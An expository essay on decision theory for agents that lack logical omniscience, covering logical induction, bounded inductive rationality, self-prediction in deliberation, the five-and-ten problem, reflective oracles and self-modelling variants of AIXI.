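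The probability calculus does not allow an agent that is certain of the rules of arithmetic to be unsure whether 1,000,003 is prime. The rules imply that it is prime, and if A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. The agent must therefore be certain of everything the rules imply, including what it has not worked out. This requirement is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish logical uncertainty, which an agent can resolve by thinking, from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which it can resolve only by observation.

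A standard argument for obeying the probability calculus is that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.27 that 1,000,003 is prime regards 27 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. The number is prime, so a bookie who has done the divisions can buy the ticket and gain 73 pence. The seller is certain to lose, whereas someone who bets on a horse against a well-informed bookie might be lucky. Only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every such bet, because a bookie needs just one logical fact that the agent lacks, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990.

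But it isn't obviously irrational to lose a bet to someone who has done more arithmetic. The standard may simply be too strict.

### Leaving implications open

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as a person knows. The number 1,000,003 is prime, so it is logically impossible for it to have a divisor other than 1 and itself, but this remains a possibility for someone who hasn't found out otherwise. The rule about implications then applies only to implications the person knows about.

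Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to explain how already known facts can support a theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for. When general relativity turned out to imply the shift, physicists counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. Bayes' rule doesn't seem to explain why, because evidence that already has a credence of 1 can't change any other credence.

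Garber answered that the physicists had learned something new, namely that the theory implied the shift. He gave this implication its own credence, as if it were an ordinary unsettled fact. His main requirement was that anyone certain of a theory, and certain that it implies some claim, also be certain of that claim.

Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.1 and knows that it predicts a definite shift, but hasn't calculated which. If the theory is true, the prediction must match the shift that astronomers observed. Suppose that if it is false, the prediction has a 10 percent chance of matching by luck. Finding a match raises the physicist's credence to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53.

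Garber's agent must still recognize everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", which can be as hard as solving the logical puzzles that make exact inference intractable. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the more basic problem of what credence an agent should have before it finds a proof. Under Garber's account, the person with the unfinished divisions may have a credence of 0.27, but 0.99 would be just as acceptable.

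An agent can't fill this gap by choosing starting credences for all mathematical statements and updating them with each new proof, as MIRI explains. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can compute credences consistent with a theory as rich as arithmetic, so any starting credences a program can compute contain no correct hypothesis. As the agent updates on more true statements, its credences swing wildly, much like those of an agent with two false hypotheses about a fair coin.

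### Choosing between $100 and a box

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, the economist Barton Lipman (1999) starts from choices instead of credences. He imagines offering someone either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box pays $200 in every consistent state. Savage's framework therefore treats it as the same act as receiving $200 for certain, and cannot represent the person's doubt about the digit.

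Philosophers had already suggested adding states that are logically impossible but that the agent treats as possible, such as one in which the digit is 1. But simply adding every such state to Savage's model causes problems. To cover bets on any of the first 10,000 digits, the model would need at least 100,000 states, only one of which is really possible, and the agent would have to rank a vast number of extra acts. Savage's theory also relies on what the agent would prefer after learning that any given event had occurred. With impossible states, one such event could be that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A, and nobody has sensible preferences about that.

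Lipman instead works out the impossible states from the agent's choices. He assumes we know how the agent would rank ordinary acts after receiving any consistent set of information. If the agent ranks acts the same way after two logically equivalent sets, Lipman treats it as recognizing the equivalence. If the rankings differ, he adds an impossible state in which one set is true and the other is not.

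He then proves a representation theorem. Given either of two mild technical assumptions, we can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility over the possible and impossible states together if and only if two conditions hold:

- After each set of information, numbers can represent the agent's ranking of acts.
- The agent's view of which information is more informative is orderly. If A is at least as informative to it as B, and B as C, then A is at least as informative as C. A is also at least as informative as a collection of statements exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement alone.

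(Here A is at least as informative as B if A implies B and adding B to A doesn't change the agent's choices.)

Suppose someone gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1 and values money in proportion to its amount. The box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to them, so they would prefer $190 for certain. They are turning down a certain $200 for $190 on the usual analysis, but on Lipman's, their choice shows that they think the digit could be 1.

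An observer can't tell from an agent's choices exactly which impossible states it has in mind, because different sets of states can fit the same behaviour. Extra states can also represent an agent whose logic is perfect but who violates another of Savage's axioms, so they don't always mean that the agent failed to work something out. The observer may also never see enough of the agent's choices under different information to test the theory conclusively.

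The second condition also excludes an important kind of limited agent, one with a fixed amount of time to think, as Lipman acknowledges. Suppose a student has ten minutes, which is enough to work out B from A or C from B, but not C from A. For this student, A is as informative as B, and B is as informative as C, but A is not as informative as C.

Even where the theory applies, it describes an agent's credences without evaluating them. It requires the agent to give some probability to the states that are really possible, but it would also describe someone who is 99 percent sure that the box is empty.

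### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for judging such credences. They imagine that every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps adding to a list of proved theorems.

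The traders in this market are computer programs, and each must produce its trading strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's shares on a given day, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved by that day. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and labellings, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

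Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and then makes a profit of 50 cents a day without limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them, and an agent whose credences are prices that meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

A logical inductor has a weaker version of immunity to Dutch books. The bookie who knows that 1,000,003 is prime can still make 73 pence from it, but nobody using a quick method to find such opportunities can make unlimited money at limited risk.

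### How to build the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices, using the following construction:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders. To do this, list every pairing of a program with a time limit, and cancel a program's order if it doesn't finish in time.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget under any labelling that fits the proved theorems.
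3. Combine the copies into one large firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k.
4. Each day, find prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, where n is the day, however the sentences turn out.

The weights ensure that the firm can't lose more than Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, because the firm holds a fixed share of that trader's position and can lose at most $2 on the others. But by the last step, the firm's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the firm can't exploit the market, and therefore no trader can.

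Finding the prices in the last step is the hardest part, because the firm's orders depend on the prices. Suppose we raise the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. A computer can find a close enough approximation by trying sets of prices one after another.

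The need for continuity is clearest with a sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A share of the sentence is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If its orders must change gradually with the price, then at some price it neither buys nor sells.

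### What the prices guarantee

A logical inductor learns to believe theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a quick program writes out one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer and longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proof. Otherwise a trader could profit forever by buying these theorems whenever they sold for less than, say, 95 cents and holding them until their proofs appeared. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

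It also learns frequencies when it can't find a better pattern. Suppose that each day it must assign a credence to a new claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. If one in ten of these claims is true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset with a different share, then its credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 10 percent as n grows, which is the sensible credence for a digit it can't compute.

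The prime number is less straightforward, because computers can test whether a number is prime in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its number of digits. If the inductor had to judge a number with n digits on day n, traders could run the test, and its credences would have to approach 0 or 1. It would hold a credence based on how common primes are only temporarily, while it was still learning.

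There is also no program that can calculate how long this learning will take for every provable sentence. If there were, we could use it to decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, and no program can do that. For any sentence, we would calculate a deadline for the inductor's credence to rise above each level below 1 and stay there. We would then watch its credence while searching for a proof. Eventually we would either find a proof or see the credence miss a deadline, because an inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence always settles below 1.

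The criterion therefore doesn't determine what an agent should believe about 1,000,003 today. We could replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with any others, and it would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and it doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, which an agent would need to do when making a decision.

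### Testing promises of reward

An agent could choose by maximizing expected utility with these credences, but bets on what would happen if it took an action are settled only if it takes that action. Suppose a courier never takes the ferry because he believes it is very slow. Every bet on how long the ferry would take is called off, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. Occasionally choosing at random would solve this, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer don't think rationality should require it (*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, 2023).

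In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each decision and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

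- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent gets this evidence by sometimes following the recommendation. The hypothesis's record, Σ (reward − promise), summing over these tests, must fall without limit.

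Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1 and a guaranteed sum that varies from day to day. It has no way to predict the digits, which are 1 half the time. If a hypothesis recommends the guaranteed sum and promises exactly that amount, the agent always receives what was promised, so it can't go on rejecting the hypothesis. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the guaranteed sum. The ticket pays 50 pence on average, so the agent also can't go on rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 49 pence, or 49.9 pence.

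The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the higher of 50 pence and the certain sum. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the ticket when the certain sum is below 50 pence and take the sum when it is above 50 pence, with exceptions that become negligible over time.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of that reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can't keep winning. To give every hypothesis further chances, the agent also pays hypothesis i an allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount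 over time, but the total paid per round shrinks towards zero. After 1,000 rounds the agent has paid about 12.3 in allowances, so it has overestimated its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases, no agent can cover every hypothesis computable within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself. An agent can therefore be rational in this sense only relative to hypotheses that need less computing time than it does.

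In return, the agent gets some protection against being exploited. If every decision includes an option that is easy to identify and guarantees a reward that is easy to calculate, its average reward will eventually be at least the average of those guarantees. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable but have a known average.

Neither requirement constrains any single decision, so an agent could choose badly a million times and still meet both. Oesterheld and colleagues say that such an agent need not treat remote digits of π as even bets from the start, and that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. Unlike Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the auction doesn't need a designer who has already found the best program, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

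The theory also includes only the reward from the current decision, so an agent has no reason to accept a lower reward today for a better choice tomorrow. And the agent has to test hypotheses by following them. This is reasonable for small bets on digits, but a courier who tests a recommendation to drive across a flooded bridge may die.

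## How can an agent include itself in the model it decides with?

An agent's own next act is one of the consequences it has not yet worked out. Having a credence about this act is odd, because a courier who already knows she will take the bridge seems to have nothing left to decide. But an agent whose model is wrong about itself will plan badly.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some of the rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. If the robot assumes it will always do what it decides, it will keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth also describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't certain that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning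 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that it will swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent should have no credences about which of its options it will choose. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis. The weak thesis is only that the agent gives none of its options a credence of 0 or 1.

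Spohn's argument concerns bets. Someone with a credence of 0.45 in rain should pay up to 45 percent of the prize for a ticket that wins if it rains. Suppose the detour is worth 8 to the courier and the bridge 5, and a bookie offers her tickets that win if she takes the bridge:

| Price | Prize | Price as a share of the prize | Value of the bridge with a winning ticket | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
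| 1 | 3 | 33% | 7 | No |
| 40 | 44 | 91% | 9 | Yes |

She refuses a ticket priced at 33 percent of the prize but buys one priced at 91 percent, and no credence could explain both choices. She cares only whether the net gain is large enough to make the bridge better than the detour.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a different argument. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the courier takes the detour, which she prefers anyway. She should be willing to pay any price up to £1, because she can take the detour and win. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will take the detour and won't take the bridge. But Levi thinks that an agent who is certain she won't take the bridge can't regard it as one of her options. Only the best options would then remain, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks an agent can have credences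 about her options but can't use them to calculate expected values, which makes them useless for deciding. He doesn't claim that such credences are incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that the courier might buy the ticket and take the detour as a package, yet hesitate to buy the ticket if she had any doubt about what she would do next. Levi replies that she controls both the purchase and the route, so there is no room for doubt. Both arguments assume that an agent's credences must show in her bets. But a bet on one's own act is a poor test of credence because it changes one's reasons for acting, so the test's failure doesn't show that the agent has no credence.

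The strong thesis also has an awkward consequence. Last night the courier may have had a credence of 0.9 that she would take the bridge, because her log shows that she usually does. This morning she has the same log, but she must give up that credence as soon as she starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests a milder version, in which she keeps the credence for other purposes but doesn't use it in choosing. Levi's thesis covers only the present choice, so she may still predict what she will do tomorrow.

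In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for credences about one's options. Katia Vavova replies that he refutes bad arguments but misses the most plausible version of the thesis.

Such credences can describe how deliberation unfolds. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted her choice and is waiting in the city where he expects her to be. Let p be her credence that she will flee, and suppose her credence that Death is in Aleppo is also p. If survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1, staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 10(1 − p) − 1. The more she expects to choose one option, the better the other looks, and the two are equal at p = 0.45.

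*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) models deliberation as this kind of gradual change in credences. In its example, the process ends when the traveller would flee with probability 0.474. Every other act has the same expected utility at that point, but fleeing with this probability is the only choice she would not want to change after learning she had made it. To reason this way, she needs a credence about her own act.

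*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a weaker claim than Levi's. It proposes that if an agent is free to choose, its act cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it never chooses at random. A simple example is an agent that hears every prediction and does the opposite, and Wolpert's theorems on inference rest on a similar contradiction. But this rules out only certain predictions in certain situations, so it gives the courier no reason to avoid having a credence about taking her usual route.

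### Acts inside and outside the model

In Savage's theory, the agent has credences about states but not about its own acts, such as whether it will take the bridge. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state.

The agent must also rank every possible rule of this kind. The courier has only two routes, but her original table has four states and five different travel times, so there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to assign times to states. These include impossible assignments, such as one that gives her a 20-minute trip by bridge whenever the bridge is closed.

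In Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed further, acts are propositions, like everything else the agent has beliefs about. "I will take the bridge" has a credence and a value, and so does "the bridge is closed". If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The night before a trip, a courier who has a credence of 0.9 that she will take the bridge can expect the trip to take 0.9 × 37.5 + 0.1 × 42.5 = 38 minutes. She needs a credence about her own act to work this out.

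The courier doesn't need a credence about which route she will take in order to choose between them. The value of the bridge is an average over what may happen if she takes it, and this average is the same whether her credence that she will take it is 0.9 or 0.1. Rabinowicz points out that a supporter of the strong thesis could therefore keep a version of Jeffrey's theory in which acts have no credences. However, her other credences can still determine a credence for an act. Suppose a friend predicts the bridge on 80 percent of the days she takes it and 40 percent of the days she doesn't, and she takes it on two thirds of the days when the friend predicts it and a quarter of the others. These four figures are consistent only if she takes the bridge half the time.

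One argument for Jeffrey and Bolker's theory comes from subjective naturalism, a view that treats the agent as part of the physical world. On this view, the agent's model should cover everything the agent can meaningfully consider, including facts about itself, and shouldn't make the agent evaluate anything it regards as impossible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement, because it leaves out the agent's beliefs about its acts and includes the impossible trips. A defender of Savage can include the agent in the model by broadening what counts as a state, but the agent would still have to evaluate impossible acts.

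A drawback of leaving out impossible acts is that an act with a credence of zero has no defined value. The agent finds the value of B by dividing by P(B), which gives 0/0 if it is certain that it won't do B. Subjective naturalists can reply that such an agent doesn't need a value for B. If someone learns that the other room contained $100 and says "I should have chosen that one", the useful part of the thought is often a lesson about which room to choose next time.

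That works for an agent whose certainty is well founded. But an agent that is certain it will take the worse option needs to know what would happen if it took the better one. Rabinowicz suggests letting the agent have beliefs about what follows from B even when its credence in B is zero, but then the usual formula no longer determines what those beliefs should be.

### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows how such beliefs can go wrong. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. In the version Demski and Garrabrant describe, the agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its universe, which simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

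If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y.

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though this rule looks safe.

The proof it finds is of a statement we can call P: "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The reasoning goes as follows:

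1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
5. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof.

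Every step is valid, and P is true. Once the agent takes the five, "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" are both true in this logical sense. The mistake is to read P as describing what would happen if the agent acted differently. More thought doesn't help, because the agent's reasoning makes P true.

One remedy is to have the agent search through proofs about what its acts lead to, starting with the shortest. In this simple universe, it quickly proves that taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. But the misleading proof is also short, and it hardly gets longer when the universe gets more complicated. If we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the agent may find the misleading proof first.

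Another approach is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since even an agent that knows its own code can't be certain that its hardware will work. This avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, worth 5, although the right path is worth 10. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then do something disastrous, worth −20. It therefore values the right path at −20 and keeps going left. A logical inductor can also be unsure of what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving up logical omniscience doesn't by itself solve the problem.

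The agent could instead try each act occasionally and learn from the results, a policy called epsilon-exploration. If it takes the five one time in a hundred, it loses an average of only 5 cents per choice. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is a rule that makes the agent choose a different act whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

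Exploration works well for picking up money, but it can mislead an agent whose behavior others can predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing once, at random, might benefit the applicant because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but if the applicant were the kind of person who steals, the interviewer would notice and hire someone else. An agent that explores at random learns only the results of thefts the interviewer couldn't predict.

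People have no trouble taking the ten. If asked what would make them choose the five, someone might say they would have to be blind. This strange answer does no harm, because they still conclude that the five is worse. Nobody can fully explain how people do this. The problem looks easy from the outside because we can imagine putting different agents into the same universe and comparing the results. An agent inside that universe can't do this, because it is already one of those agents.

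### Agents that predict one another

Self-prediction also becomes difficult for an agent when other agents are trying to predict it. A learning agent usually needs a prior that gives positive probability to the others' true behaviour, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonable set of hypotheses that gives every agent such a prior.

Considering a larger set of strategies doesn't solve the problem. If an agent considers every strategy a computer could follow, its own best response may be one that no computer can follow, so an opponent with the same hypotheses will not have considered it. Simulation doesn't work either. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each run the other's program to predict its move, the programs keep starting copies of each other and neither ever makes a move.

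Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it. A reflective oracle can, because it is allowed to answer some of them at random. Given a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may consult the oracle, and a number p, it answers the question "Does M output 1 with a probability greater than p?" as follows:

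- If the probability is greater than p, it says yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may say either, with any probability.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.7, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes 30 percent of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.7. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold, so there is no contradiction.

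The oracle also works for games. Suppose Ann wins a penny if her coin matches Bob's, and Bob wins if the coins differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability greater than 1/2. The only consistent answers make both players show heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. They reach it by reasoning about each other as ordinary parts of the world, without being told the solution.

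No computer can run a reflective oracle, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a limit-computable one exists, even for programs with any finite number of possible outputs. A program can keep revising its guess at each of the oracle's answers, and the guesses eventually settle on the right ones, but the program can't in general tell when they have settled. An agent with a deadline may therefore have to act on a guess that is still wrong. Demski and Garrabrant also note that agents built on reflective oracles have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Reflective oracles thus show that agents can predict one another without contradiction, but they don't provide a method that a bounded agent could use.

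### AIXI and its self-predicting variants

Hutter's AIXI is the starting point for most recent work on agents that model themselves. At each step it takes an act and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs q that could be producing the percepts in response to its acts. The weight it gives to a sequence of percepts, given its acts, is

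Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summing over all programs q that answer those acts with those percepts,

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts for 1,024 times as much. AIXI then considers every sequence of acts and percepts up to some future date. It picks the act with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best act at every later step.

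AIXI takes its own acts as inputs to its hypotheses and never predicts them. Wyeth remarks in a footnote that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction. This isn't a problem in the swimmer example, because AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, but it is a problem for the robot in the radioactive room.

Self-AIXI does predict its own acts. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave it two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It updates both as it goes. The value of an act a after a history h is

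Q(h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ω(π | h) × Q(h, a; π, ν), summing over all environments ν and policies π,

where w and ω are its credences in the environment and the policy, and Q(h, a; π, ν) is the value of doing a now and following π afterwards in ν. Self-AIXI takes the act with the highest value. It doesn't plan its later acts, because it expects to behave as its self-model predicts. Each choice is at least a slight improvement on that prediction, and the self-model then learns from it.

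A self-predicting agent can reuse what it has already worked out, whereas AIXI plans everything again at each step. In experiments with small, computable versions of both agents, the self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, on average. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy, and that it is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how far it falls short of the best policy after acts it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth objects that they gave no example of a set of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, though reflective oracles can supply one. He also argues that the off-policy condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The swimmer violates this condition. It would swim if it jumped, but it never jumps,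 so it never gets the evidence that would correct its low estimate of its own ability.

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with the clearer requirement that the agent be almost certain it will keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked his proof as broken, because the agent may still underestimate the value of acts it doesn't take. The five-and-ten agent makes a similar mistake.

Self-AIXI is not a theory of an agent smaller than its world. No computer can calculate its credences over the largest sets of hypotheses, and a set small enough to compute may leave out the true environment, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

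Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a more direct way of putting AIXI into its own model. Their joint AIXI has a single set of hypotheses that predict its acts and percepts together, so its acts count as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally probable hypotheses. In the first, a bridge is open and the agent takes it with probability 0.9. In the second, the bridge is closed and the agent takes it with probability 0.3. When the agent calculates the value of taking the bridge, its credence that the bridge is open rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

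Researchers had generally assumed that this approach would fail because the agent's acts are too complicated for any of its hypotheses to predict. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail. In their example, each percept repeats the agent's last act. For some sequence of acts, joint AIXI never settles on expecting the next percept to match the act. Ordinary AIXI learns the pattern easily because it doesn't have to predict its own acts.

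They also proved a positive result about joint AIXI, whose distribution reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. If this probability is instead divided among the possible next symbols, the agent eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes.

Both results account for the worst acts the agent could choose. Joint AIXI may never choose the acts that confuse it, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. The positive result may not extend to environments that involve chance. A bounded agent can't use either version, since both require AIXI's unlimited computation.

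Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which considers environments that may consult a reflective oracle. The agent can consult the oracle too, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other such agents. They consider its need for unlimited computing power its only serious limitation. Wyeth combined this approach with Self-AIXI's method of planning only one step ahead. The resulting agent can learn that radiation corrupts its actions. It also gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it can't divide by zero when it considers an unlikely action. It is an open question what happens when that probability becomes extremely small.

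*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to groups of agents. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent favours simpler universes, and a universe takes fewer bits to describe if its agents resemble one another. The agent therefore starts out expecting other agents to be somewhat like itself, and it treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

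How an agent includes itself in its model can change what it does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If an agent believes with probability q that the other will make the same choice, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. By this calculation, it should cooperate if q is above 2/3. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends defecting for any q, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. The dispute resembles the one about whether the absent-minded driver makes one choice or two.

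Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe will come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs about how its choices relate to everyone else's. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions nobody takes. An agent that always cooperates because it expects others to copy its defections may never learn whether they would.

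Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so these agents also need unlimited computing power. They suggest that the theory may still be a useful idealization of language models, which can predict both their own observations and their own actions, but the theorem covers only the idealized agents.

Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded agents. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a notepad, so studying it tells us little about when a bounded agent should use one. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put an agent entirely inside its world, as a set of bits in the computation that runs the universe. They evaluate the agent from the point of view of an outside designer, much as in bounded optimality, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory makes enough assumptions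 to be useful.

### Trusting a later self

A bounded agent could instead model itself only in outline. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone visiting a new city may plan a driving route without planning every step, trusting themselves to work out the rest when they get there. Standard Bayesian theory can't represent this because it assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient agent that knows it will act rationally also knows exactly what it will do.

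It is hard to say when an agent is justified in trusting its future self. If it does so because it assumes that whatever its own reasoning proves is true, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self without this assumption can be consistent, but it may put things off forever. A courier who is sure she will deliver a parcel tomorrow has no reason to deliver it today, and tomorrow she can reason the same way. Demski and Garrabrant report that existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.
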